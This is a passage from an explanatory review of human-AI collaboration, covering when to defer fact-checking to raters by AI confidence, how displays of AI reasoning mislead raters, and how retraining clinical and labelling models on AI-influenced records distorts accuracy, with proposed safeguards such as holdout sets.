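A developer who used the unaided figure would underestimate people by 4 points and send them too few statements. However, Agarwal and colleagues did not run this policy, so the 65.3 per cent is a forecast. It also depends on people knowing the new share of true statements, which a designer can ensure by telling them. If people had to work out the share themselves, they might learn it slowly or get it wrong, as the clinicians may have done when the AI deferred to them.

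### Splitting cases by the AI's confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, directly measured the effects of different displays. They worked at Google DeepMind on how people can oversee AI systems whose output is becoming hard to check. Raters recruited through Prolific, who had no special training in fact-checking, judged whether sentences from a chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and specially trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels.

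The AI that checked the sentences was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It checked every sentence 50 times. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, then took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of remaining attempts that gave that verdict as its confidence, which therefore ran from 0.5 to 1.

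They then kept the AI's verdict when confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise had raters decide by majority vote. This sent 280 sentences, about 15 per cent, to the raters.

| | All sentences (%) | The 280 low-confidence sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7 | 60.5 |
| Unaided raters, majority vote | 80.6 | 71.3 |
| AI above the threshold, raters below | 89.3 | 71.3 |

The gain comes from the last column, where raters beat the AI by about 11 points on 15 per cent of the sentences, which adds 1.6 points overall. The researchers picked the threshold using the same sentences they report results on, so the reported gain is probably a little too high. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also improved on the AI alone, so the gain is unlikely to be entirely luck.

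### Eight kinds of help for raters

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could help raters on the sentences where it was less accurate than they were. They ran ten experiments with about 72 people in each. In one experiment, raters had no help. In eight, they saw different parts of the AI's output, and in the last they saw a "debate", which paired an argument that the sentence was accurate with an argument that it was not.

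Two of the eight displays left out the AI's conclusions. One showed only its search results, and the other also showed the quotations it had selected as evidence. The other six combined its reasoning, verdict and confidence in different ways. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences. The approximate figures follow from the effects and averages that Jain and colleagues report.

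| What raters saw | All (%) | AI's verdict right (%) | AI's verdict wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68 | about 78 | about 53 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 70 | 84 | about 46 |
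| Debate | 64.9 | no clear change | no clear change |

Accuracy was between about 69 and 71 per cent with each of the remaining three displays, which showed a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. Only the search results with quotations raised accuracy significantly.

There is a trade-off in the group's net switching rates, calculated as for the wildlife photographs. With the quotations, reasoning and verdict, raters corrected about half of the answers they would have got wrong when the AI was right (*c* ≈ 0.5), but abandoned about a quarter of their right answers when the AI was wrong (*a* ≈ 0.27). With the quotations alone, *c* was 0.28 and *a* was zero. On sentences where the AI is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the lower *a* matters more than the lower *c*.

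Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on the AI when its verdict appears with its reasoning or its confidence, but not when the verdict appears alone. The evidence for that distinction is weak. Showing the verdict with the AI's confidence lowered raters' accuracy on cases the AI got wrong by about 8 points, which was just significant. The other three displays lowered it by about 4 to 8 points. None of these drops was significant, though the largest came close. All six displays that included the AI's reasoning or conclusions probably misled some raters, and those with both reasoning and a verdict misled them most.

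The quotations may have helped even when the verdict was wrong because the AI can find a useful source and then misread it. The quotations give the rater new information without the AI's mistake. The debate had twice as much text as any other display, and raters may have ignored it. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not reduce the harm from showing the reasoning and verdict.

### Practice changes the result

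To combine several raters' answers, Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with quotations on a larger scale. The majority vote was right on 84.5 per cent of the low-confidence sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 when unaided raters judged those sentences. But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unaided comparison came from the first round, so part of the 2-point gain could come from practice.

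A third round supports that suspicion. By then, unaided individual raters were right on 74.1 per cent of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3, and the system's accuracy was 90.3 per cent when raters had no help. Showing raters search results and quotations made a negligible difference, bringing the system to 90.5 per cent. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered individual raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent.

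The AI stayed the same, but as the raters improved, they made fewer errors for it to correct and gave more right answers that it could turn into wrong ones. A display that had roughly no net effect on beginners therefore did harm later. A hospital or platform that tests its display on newcomers should expect the same problem as those newcomers improve.

### Does help move the threshold?

The best threshold is roughly the confidence at which the AI and the raters are equally accurate. Help that makes raters more accurate should raise this threshold, because they would then be more accurate than the AI on some sentences above the old one. Jain and colleagues therefore had assisted raters judge all 611 sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or lower, not just the 280. They also suggested that a display with a verdict, though misleading on hard cases, might be best where the AI is more reliable.

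In the third round, the best threshold barely changed. With majority votes, it was 0.70 both for unaided raters and for raters shown quotations, and the system scored 90.4 and 90.7 per cent respectively. With the fuller displays, the best threshold was 0.70 or 0.72, and the system did slightly worse. Using different displays at different levels of confidence did not help either.

The switching rates suggest why. Suppose raters respond to each display as they did on the low-confidence sentences, but the AI is right more often. Individual raters shown quotations beat the AI only if it is right on fewer than about 76 per cent of sentences. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict improves their accuracy only if the AI is right on more than about 74 per cent, and they still beat the AI only up to about 76 per cent. Showing the verdict is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range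 between about 74 and 76 per cent. Above that range, the AI should usually decide alone.

The AI's confidence may also be a poor guide to which cases people should take. The follow-up *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* split 1,886 items on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception in the same way. The system scored 69.3 per cent, only 0.4 points more than the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9 per cent of items, and the AI's confidence did not identify them. The fact-checking result depends on the AI's confidence indicating fairly well when the AI is likely to be wrong.

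### Predicting a display that nobody has tested

A designer can use V to forecast the accuracy of any rule for which cases the AI decides, combined with any display that varies only how much of the AI's estimate people see. The designer can also forecast the effect of a new AI without recruiting anyone, if people respond to its estimates as they did to the old one's. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it was right on 86.4 per cent of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would send people 13.9 per cent of the statements, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

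V can also be used to predict the effect of exaggerating the AI's confidence, which Vodrahalli and colleagues found could make people more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an exaggerated display would bring accuracy to 74.7 per cent if people kept taking the numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3 per cent, slightly below the 73.5 per cent predicted for unexaggerated numbers.

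But V cannot predict the effect of showing quotations, reasoning or a debate. These give the person information beyond the AI's probability, so two displays with the same probability can lead to very different accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the AI's confidence on the 280 sentences was always between 0.50 and 0.62, so V would predict almost no difference between showing the confidence and hiding it. That fits the small effect of adding confidence to the full display, but V cannot account for the 6-point gain from quotations. Agarwal and colleagues leave explanations and free conversation with the AI to later work.

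Jain and colleagues did not have to assume how people combine information, because they measured the accuracy of people who saw each display. However, results for the eight displays only hint at how accurate people would be with a new one. A designer could guess that a display with two contrasting quotations would mislead less than one with a verdict, but would have to test it. The measurements do allow forecasts for other thresholds up to 0.75, because raters also judged the sentences involved.

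A designer could combine the two methods by measuring how accuracy varies with the AI's confidence under each display, then choosing the display, or the AI alone, with the highest accuracy at each confidence level. These curves would still need regular updating. Agarwal and colleagues found little change in accuracy over the 30 or 40 statements that each person judged, but Jain and colleagues' raters improved by about 7 points between rounds, enough to turn a harmless display into a harmful one.

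## Hospital records: retraining a model on decisions it influenced

In the fact-checking experiments, the correct labels came from a source other than the people the AI advised. Hospitals often have no such separate source. They take the right answer for a past case from the patient's record, and once a model advises clinicians, its predictions affect what they do and what they write in that record. Patients, equipment and treatments change, so developers periodically retrain the model on recent records. The new model then learns partly from the old model's advice, and if a deferral rule is fitted on the same records, that advice also affects which answers the rule counts as correct.

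### When a wrong prediction comes true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop for a model that predicts death in intensive care. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctors believe the prediction and switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms but no longer tries to cure, and the patient dies. The hospital correctly records the death, and the next model learns from that record that patients like this one die. The opposite error does not distort the records in this way, because a dying patient who is predicted to live gets treatment and dies anyway.

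The researchers used MIMIC-IV records from a Boston hospital, covering 1996 to 2019, for 31,269 patients who had stayed at least 48 hours. About 10 per cent of these patients died. The researchers trained a model on the earliest years and then updated it with later patients. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed the record to "died" with a fixed probability, which they call the clinician's trust. No clinician took part. At 100 per cent trust, every false prediction of death is recorded as a death.

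At full trust, the false positive rate (the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death) rose with each update, even though the researchers reset the threshold every time to hold the rate at 20 per cent. They had to set the threshold on records that the model had already altered, so it was too low for other patients. The AUC of a logistic regression model hardly changed because the model still ranked patients in about the same order, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would miss the problem.

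On clean records, a random forest updated every year did much better than one that was never updated, but it did worse when its own predictions had influenced the records used to retrain it.

Lower trust slowed the damage. The researchers also tried a rule meant to reduce trust as the model got worse, setting trust to 1 minus the model's false positive rate on the original, unaltered patients. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest. The random forest's threshold rose quickly during the updates, so it made fewer false alarms on the original patients and the simulated clinicians trusted it more. Real clinicians who judge a model by its original validation results could also trust it more as it gets worse.

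Of every 100 patients in the simulation, 90 would otherwise survive, and a model with a 20 per cent false positive rate would predict death for 18 of them. If clinicians trusted the model fully, those 18 would die too, raising deaths from 10 to 28, which any hospital would surely notice. Adam and colleagues call their scenario a worst case, and it is better evidence of how the feedback loop works than of how quickly it would develop.

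### What speeds up the loop, and what slows it

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with neural networks and added data on incomes and credit risk. Most of these simulations assume that every false positive enters the record.

The developer's choices affected how well the model performed after repeated updates. On the hospital data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) gave a false positive rate of 19 per cent. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9 per cent, gave better results in the long run. When the false positive rate was 20 per cent, large networks deteriorated faster than simple ones, because they can fit wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did no extra harm if developers kept all the old data, but they did if developers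 trained only on a recent window, which soon contains only records the model has influenced.

The two papers tried several ways to repair the training data.

| Remedy | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Drop every new patient for whom the old model predicted death | Best in both papers |
| Drop recorded deaths at random until the death rate looks normal | Nearly as good |
| Drop the predicted deaths about which the model was least confident | Worse than dropping at random in 2020, some benefit in 2022 |
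| Reweight cases so that training agrees with a small clean dataset | Second best in 2022, but slows learning when there is no loop |
| Allow in the loss for a known rate of false deaths | Some benefit, at almost no cost |
| Search for individual labels that make the model worse | Found few of the wrong labels |

Dropping every predicted death is crude because it also discards patients whose deaths the model predicted correctly. It improved AUC on these data even without a feedback loop, so part of its success may be specific to this dataset. The last row suggests that cleaning the records afterwards is difficult. The search methods can find labels that are wrong at random, but these wrong labels follow a pattern that the model created.

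Adam and colleagues also suggest a test for the loop. If the model suddenly seems to predict a larger share of deaths after deployment, its false predictions may be coming true. In a simulation with a model trained on 100 patients, the test gave a warning after 30 new patients, but by then the false positive rate had risen from 20 to 46 per cent.

### Changed outcomes and changed labels

If a radiologist reports an opacity that isn't there because the AI predicted one, her report is wrong, but a panel could correct it by rereading the X-ray. In the intensive care example, the record is correct, but nobody can look up what would have happened with treatment. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between decisions that change the outcome and decisions that change the data used for retraining. Its example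 of the first kind is a lender that charges risky borrowers more, which makes them more likely to default.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and the pressure never falls, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the record. A model retrained on such records would learn that these patients are safe. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, likewise conclude that updating a risk score becomes unreliable once clinicians act on it.

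A model's measured accuracy can therefore be misleading about whether it helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) describes models that still distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients accurately after deployment, even though using them harms patients. It adds that a decline in this ability may be a sign that the model is helping.

### A recursion for recorded labels

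When advice changes only the label, the switching rates *a* and *c* are enough for a simple model of the loop. It starts from the earlier formula for advised accuracy, which assumes two possible answers and independent errors. If the expert alone is wrong with probability e_H and the model with probability e_M, the advised label is wrong with probability

e_M · [e_H + (1 − e_H) · a] + (1 − e_M) · e_H · (1 − c)

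Now suppose the hospital trains the next model on these labels, and that the new model is wrong exactly as often as they are. Putting the result back in as the new e_M gives the error of the model after that, and so on. The error stops changing when the formula returns the same e_M that went in. Collecting terms gives

e_M · (1 − e_H) · (1 − a) = (1 − e_M) · e_H · (1 − c)

or, in odds,

e_M / (1 − e_M) = [e_H / (1 − e_H)] · (1 − c) / (1 − a)

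The table starts with a model that is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and an expert who is wrong on 20 per cent.

| How the expert uses advice | After one retraining (%) | After three (%) | In the long run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = c = 0.5 | 15.0 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| a = 0.3, c = 0.9 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| a = 0.6, c = 0.3 | 19.4 | 27.2 | 30.4 |

The long-run error does not depend on how accurate the first model was. If *a* and *c* are equal and below 1, the model's long-run error equals that of the expert working alone. It is lower only if she switches more readily when the model is right than when it is wrong.

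In the last row, the model's true accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent, but its accuracy against the recorded labels falls only from 84 to 81 per cent, because many of those labels repeat the model's own errors. The expert's unaided answers are right 80 per cent of the time and also match 81 per cent of the labels. A deferral rule fitted on this record would therefore treat the two as almost equally accurate, although the expert is wrong on 20 per cent of cases and the model on 30. With even a small fee for the expert's time, the rule would give every case to the model.

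### Where the recursion goes wrong

Independence is the assumption that fits the retraining loop least well, because a model trained on an expert's labels learns her mistakes. Suppose the expert always misses faint opacities, which appear in a fifth of X-rays, and is always right on the rest. When the model is wrong on the rest, a fraction *a* of the wrong labels survive each round, so these errors die out. On the faint opacities, the model's right answers survive only when she accepts them. Even with *c* at 0.9, fewer than half are left after seven rounds, and eventually none. The long-run error is therefore 20 per cent for any *a* and *c* below 1, compared with 3.4 per cent in the table's favourable row and 30.4 per cent in its unfavourable row.

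The recursion also assumes that a model copies the error rate of its labels. Most classifiers instead give the most common answer among similar cases, so scattered mistakes need not affect them, but they will learn the wrong answer for a kind of case on which most labels are wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on every X-ray of some kind and the expert alone is wrong on 20 per cent of them. The share of wrong labels is then 0.2 + 0.8 · *a*. If *a* is 0.3, this is 44 per cent and the next model corrects the mistake. If *a* is 0.6, it is 68 per cent and every later model repeats the mistake. Most labels are wrong when *a* is above 0.375, which is close to the 34 per cent or more that Pesapane's team measured among breast radiologists.

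One of the 2022 simulations fits this reasoning. Adam and colleagues compared two models that produced about the same number of wrong labels at the first update. The first had a 20 per cent false positive rate, but only half of its errors entered the record. The second had a 10 per cent rate, and all of its errors entered the record. The first model deteriorated less. Its errors were corrected at random, which left correct labels scattered among the wrong ones, while the second model's stricter threshold removed only the borderline errors.

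The recursion also assumes that each training set contains only new records. Keeping old records would slow the drift. The recursion holds *a* and *c* fixed too, although people may change how they use advice as they gain experience.

### When a model amplifies its own labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived a limit on how far such a loop can drift. In their setting, people label some new items themselves and let the current model label the rest without correction, and developers then retrain on everything. They follow a statistic of the labels, such as the share of healthcare workers in photographs whom the labels call nurses. A training method is *consistently calibrated* if the model's own labels match the training data on this statistic to within a small error δ, whatever the labels are. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, the drift never exceeds

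δ · (new human labels + new model labels) / new human labels

With 80 per cent of new labels coming from the model, the limit is 5δ, and with half it is 2δ.

The recursion has the same limit. If *a* equals *c*, an advised label is the model's answer with probability *a* and the expert's own with probability 1 − *a*. If each retrained model's error is δ higher than that of its labels, the long-run error is e_H + δ / (1 − *a*), where 1 / (1 − *a*) is Taori and Hashimoto's ratio. With *a* at 0.5 and δ at 2 points, the model's error settles at 24 per cent instead of 20.

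If everyone copies the model, *a* is 1 and there is no limit. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) simulated this extreme case by training language models for five generations on medical reports written by the previous generation. The later reports were less varied and less reliable for diagnosis.

Whether δ is small depends largely on how the model handles uncertain cases. Suppose two thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and one third show doctors. A model that always gives the more likely label will label every photograph "nurse", so the next dataset will contain too many nurses. If the model instead picks labels at random in the same proportions as its training data, the share of nurses stays at about two thirds.

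In one experiment, half of the training images showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of images that the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80 per cent of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Its accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset had grown tenfold. The other image experiment, which used photographs of activities in which about 70 per cent of the people were women, was much less stable. The first model already labelled 90 per cent as women. After 16 rounds the share was 97 per cent when the model supplied most of the new labels, and 95 per cent when it supplied half. A δ of 20 points is too large for the limit to guarantee anything.

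A hospital can make little use of the finding about random labels, because diagnoses shouldn't be assigned at random. Its protection therefore depends on having labels that the model did not influence. If clinicians see a prediction for every patient, the hospital has no such labels, and under Taori and Hashimoto's formula its only protection is whatever independent judgement remains in the labels clinicians give after seeing the predictions.

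### Evidence from working hospitals

The closest thing to field evidence is a study of CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to warn when patients on its medical wards are getting worse. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts after 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The researchers then simulated retraining with values based on these observations. In the scenario closest to what they had observed, about one alert in ten prevented a deterioration. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2 per cent, but the losses added up over successive rounds. Leaving patients who had an alert and then did not deteriorate out of the retraining data may reduce these losses.

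This is much milder than the results for the Boston data, but the two measure different things. The feedback loop here works by preventing outcomes, which Adam and colleagues deliberately excluded from their definition of error amplification. The retraining was still a simulation, because the team wanted to know whether to retrain CHARTwatch at all.

*The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that an existing warning system can also distort the evaluation of new models. When staff respond to the existing system's warnings, they change the outcomes that developers use to test the next system, so the problem affects even hospitals that have never retrained a model.

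Direct comparisons of training labels are missing too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reviews clinical models trained on scores from an AI judge, and finds no prospective study that isolates the effect of replacing clinicians' labels with the judge's. There are experiments on such feedback loops with human participants, but they use simpler tasks than medicine.

### Keeping some labels clean

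Testing a model before deployment can't reveal the loop. Hospitals often run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions for current patients but clinicians don't see them, so the predictions can't affect decisions. Adam and colleagues recommend that, once the model is in use, clinicians be asked for their opinion just before and just after they see its prediction, for only a random sample of patients to limit the extra work. Developers could then leave out cases on which the prediction seems unreliable. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends recording the source of each label, so that developers can separate labels from clinicians who had seen a prediction from the rest.

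Independently checking even some of the labels would reduce the long-run error. In the unfavourable row of the table, if a panel or a biopsy corrected a random fifth of the labels before each retraining, the error would fall from 30 to 20 per cent by the same recursion.

None of this shows what would have happened to a patient without the prediction that changed their treatment. To estimate that, the hospital would have to hide the prediction for some patients at random, as the bail trial in Dane County did with its risk assessments. Adam and colleagues rejected a related idea, adding randomness to the model's decisions, because clinicians might stop trusting a model that treats similar patients differently. Hiding a prediction is less likely to reduce trust, since clinicians never see conflicting answers, but it is hard to justify for a warning that may save lives.

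## Knapsack problems and text labels: corrected suggestions as ground truth

Most of the hospital simulations modelled clinicians as having a fixed probability of believing the model. Two experiments with real people show what happens when their corrected versions of a model's suggestions are used to train or score a model. In the first, *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) asked whether retraining a model on such answers would make it better or worse.

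### From model quality to the quality of people's answers

The setting is a hypothetical company whose model suggests answers to its staff. The company trains its next model on the final answers the staff submit, and the cycle repeats. Finding the true answers would cost too much, so the company judges each model only by how well it matches what the staff submitted.

What happens over time depends on a function that Sühr and colleagues call the collaborative characteristic function. It takes a model's quality, measured against the truth, and gives the average quality of people's answers when they see that model's suggestions:

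quality of people's answers = model's quality + δ

Here δ is how much the staff improve on the model's suggestions, and it can differ from model to model. If each new model copies the staff's answers perfectly, it performs as well as they do, so it is better than the previous model when δ is positive and worse when δ is negative. The process stops at a *stable point*, where δ is zero.

In the recursion for hospital records, fixed switching rates made this function a straight line with one stable point, so the accuracy of the first model did not matter in the long run. With other functions it can. Suppose staff are right 70 per cent of the time when they see a model that is 75 per cent accurate, and 88 per cent of the time when they see one that is 85 per cent accurate. With the same staff, a company that starts with the weaker model will get a worse one next, and a company that starts with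 the stronger model will get a better one. Neither company can tell whether its models are getting better or worse, because each new model matches the staff's latest answers perfectly.

### The knapsack experiment

To measure the function, Sühr and colleagues needed a task with a known best answer, so they used knapsack problems. Each problem listed 18 items with weights and values, and participants tried to pack the most valuable set without going over a weight limit. A computer can find the best set exactly, and the researchers scored each answer by its value as a percentage of the best possible value. Packing items at random until the knapsack is full scores about 60%.

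The researchers recruited people in the UK through Prolific, and 1,408 finished the study. They excluded people who reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, which left 1,289 for the analysis. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models with average scores between 72 and 92.

People who worked alone scored 90.9. With the weakest model they scored 89.4, far better than the model but slightly worse than people working alone. That drop is not statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it is after adjusting for how long people spent on each problem. With the best model people scored 92.6, about half a point more than the model, a difference that could be chance.

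So people's scores rose by only about 3 points while the model's rose by 20. If a company started with the weakest model, a single perfect retraining would raise the model's score to 89.4, and later rounds would raise it to about 92, the stable point according to Sühr and colleagues.

That is also the score of the best model they tested, so they have no data on better models. If people's scores kept rising at the same average rate, the stable point would be just under 93, so the estimate is probably close. But when the researchers counted only perfectly packed knapsacks, people improved significantly on every model, so there was no stable point in the range they tested.

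To test whether pay matters, the researchers recruited four other groups who worked alone. One group had no bonus, and the other three could earn 2, 10 or 20 pence for every point above 70. The bonuses made no difference, and all four groups scored between 88.6 and 90. The researchers did not vary the bonus for people who saw suggestions, so they have only indirect evidence that pay would not change how people use the suggestions.

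### Why retraining can stop short of the best answer

At a score of 92, the company loses 8 per cent of the possible value, partly because people sometimes submitted a solution worse than the model's, even though the screen showed the value of both. People copied better models more often, but when they did not copy a good model, their own solution was more likely to be worse than its suggestion. If everyone had submitted the better of the two solutions, the stable point would have been higher.

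Software could make that comparison automatically for knapsacks, but comparing two diagnoses would require knowing which one is right. The knapsack task is therefore a favourable case for retraining.

Imperfect copying would also lower the end point. If every new model scored 2 points below the answers it learned from, a straight line through the results for the weakest and best models would put the end point at about 90, roughly what people achieved without a model.

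To save money, Sühr and colleagues did not retrain any models. They trained all six on the best solutions, not on people's answers. A model trained on people's answers would share some of their mistakes, so the real stable point could be lower than 92.

### Labels for conversations

Researchers who study text often have people review a language model's labels, and treat the reviewed labels as the human standard. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the labels. They mainly used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Annotators could give each quote any of 20 labels, such as "family and friends" for people who influenced a health decision. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

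A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or the labels already highlighted on the form. The researchers also tested the first format with another language model, Llama 3.1, and with quotes from conversations in Boston. In all, 410 people took part.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, the majority chose between 81 and 87 per cent. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Unanimous answers were most common when the suggestions were highlighted, with all five people choosing 38 per cent of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8 per cent in the control group.

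This could change a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, "basing decisions on data" was the least common of the three personal motives for health decisions, with 4 quotes. With GPT-4's list, it had 19 and tied for second.

The suggestions did not save time either. People spent 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People also felt more confident in their answers with the suggestions.

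Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model's labels against those of the control group and those of people who had seen that model's suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the other group's. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the human labels used as ground truth had changed.

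Some of the rise may reflect better labelling. Unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, and someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, which a suggestion might bring to mind. The experiment had no verified labels that could separate better labelling from copying. Schroeder and colleagues think experts might resist the suggestions more than these annotators did.

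### How advised labels distort a model's score

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose a task has two possible answers, and the model and the expert each get 20 per cent of cases wrong, with independent errors. In 100 cases, both are right on 64, only the expert on 16, only the model on 16, and neither on 4.

If the expert labels the cases unaided, the model disagrees with 32 of her labels. If she sees the model's answer first and both switching rates are 0.5, she changes her mind in half of those cases, and the measured disagreement falls to 16. The model's true error is 20 per cent in both cases. The advised labels are no more accurate than the unaided ones, because she corrects 8 of her own errors but adopts 8 of the model's, so 20 of her labels are still wrong.

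Researchers usually reduce label errors by pooling several people's answers. This also brings the model's measured error closer to its true error if the people answered unaided, but moves it further away if they all saw that model's answers.

| Labels used to score the model | Wrong labels (%) | Model's measured error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided expert | 20 | 32 |
| Majority of three unaided experts | 10 | 26 |
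| One advised expert | 20 | 16 |
| Majority of three advised experts | 15 | 9 |

Agreement between experts is misleading too. In this example, two unaided experts agree on 68 per cent of cases and two advised experts on 76 per cent, although each expert is wrong on 20 per cent with or without advice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in the Loop* that researchers often use such agreement as evidence of good labels.

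Labels from experts who saw a model's answers also favour that model. Suppose a hospital considers replacing its model with one that is wrong on 15 per cent of cases, with errors independent of everyone else's. Against unaided labels, the new model's measured error is 29 per cent and the old model's is 32. Against labels from an expert who saw the old model's answers, the new model's measured error is still 29 per cent but the old model's is 16, so the hospital would keep the worse model.

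A deferral rule would make a similar mistake if it took the model's error rate to be 16 per cent. It would leave cases with the model, which is wrong on 20 per cent, instead of sending them to an expert who is wrong on 18 per cent.

These figures assume independent errors. If instead both are wrong on 9 cases and both right on 69, unaided labels give a measured error of 22 per cent, which is close to the truth. Advised labels give 11 per cent, which is even further from the truth than when errors are independent.

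### Which errors get past reviewers

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures presented as AI suggestions. The researchers had written the suggestions, so they controlled every error, and experts had already established the right answers. People caught 82 per cent of the errors resembling typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. The errors left in the labels therefore followed a pattern, which a model trained on those labels could learn.

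People who were more sceptical about AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, as in the knapsack experiment. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer than the other half. They missed more errors but rejected fewer good suggestions, so their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher.

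### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is to have people label a random share of cases without any advice. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, call this share a *holdout set*. They study risk scores that guide treatment, where patients in the holdout set lose whatever benefit the score brings. A larger set costs more of these patients, while a smaller one gives the next model less to learn from. With N patients, of whom n are in the holdout set, they minimise

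total cost = n · (cost per patient without a score) + (N − n) · (cost per patient with a score trained on n patients)

Suppose going without the score harms each patient by 1 unit, and the errors of a score trained on n patients harm each later patient by 100/n units. Total harm is then lowest when 10 · √N of the N patients go without the score. That is 1,000 patients out of 10,000 (10 per cent), or 10,000 out of a million (1 per cent). To get clean data, a small hospital therefore has to withhold the score from a much larger share of its patients than a large health system does.

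Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that treating patients differently seems ethically doubtful, but argue that the alternatives are often worse, because a score that developers update on contaminated records is inaccurate for everyone. Their argument is weakest where going without a score could kill someone. It is much stronger for chest X-rays like those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where seeing the prediction did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Hiding the prediction on some of those X-rays would have done the patients little or no harm.

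Hospitals cannot use patients who had a score but no treatment as a holdout set, since the score also influenced the decision not to treat them. Staff may also apply what they have learned from the score to patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that some staff could treat only holdout patients, which would limit this but be hard to organise on a small ward.

An easier safeguard is to record what the screen displayed with every label, including the model's version, its answer and the layout of the form. The layout matters because highlighted labels and required corrections both changed what people did. Developers can then avoid scoring a model on labels that it influenced. They cannot use the record to recover what an expert would have said unaided, so it is of little use if everyone always sees the advice.

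Storing the expert's first judgement before showing her the prediction preserves her unaided answer, and the hospital does not have to withhold advice from anyone. But it takes extra time, and her first answers may drift towards the model's, as participants' answers did in Noti and Chen's experiment. She may also take less care over an answer she knows she can revise.

Unaided labels can still be wrong, as the measured error of 32 per cent in the example shows. Sühr and colleagues therefore recommend that companies have outside experts confirm decisions, or follow up patients to see whether the diagnosis was right. They say companies should, at a minimum, train only on decisions they have good reason to trust.

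The hospital needs to check only a sample. With 400 randomly chosen cases, it could measure a 20 per cent error rate with a standard error of 2 points. Having five readers judge each case would cost about $20,000 at Agarwal and colleagues' figure of about $10 per reading, and specialists would probably charge more.

Checking only the cases where the model and the label disagree would save money but miss most of the model's errors. In the example with one advised expert, those 16 disagreements contain only 8 of the model's 20 errors. In the other 12, the expert was also wrong or switched to the model's wrong answer, so the sample has to include cases where the model and the label agree.

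The hospital would also have to repeat the check for each task. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, compared GPT-4's labels with people's and found that GPT-4's were generally good but varied widely in quality between tasks, even within the same dataset.
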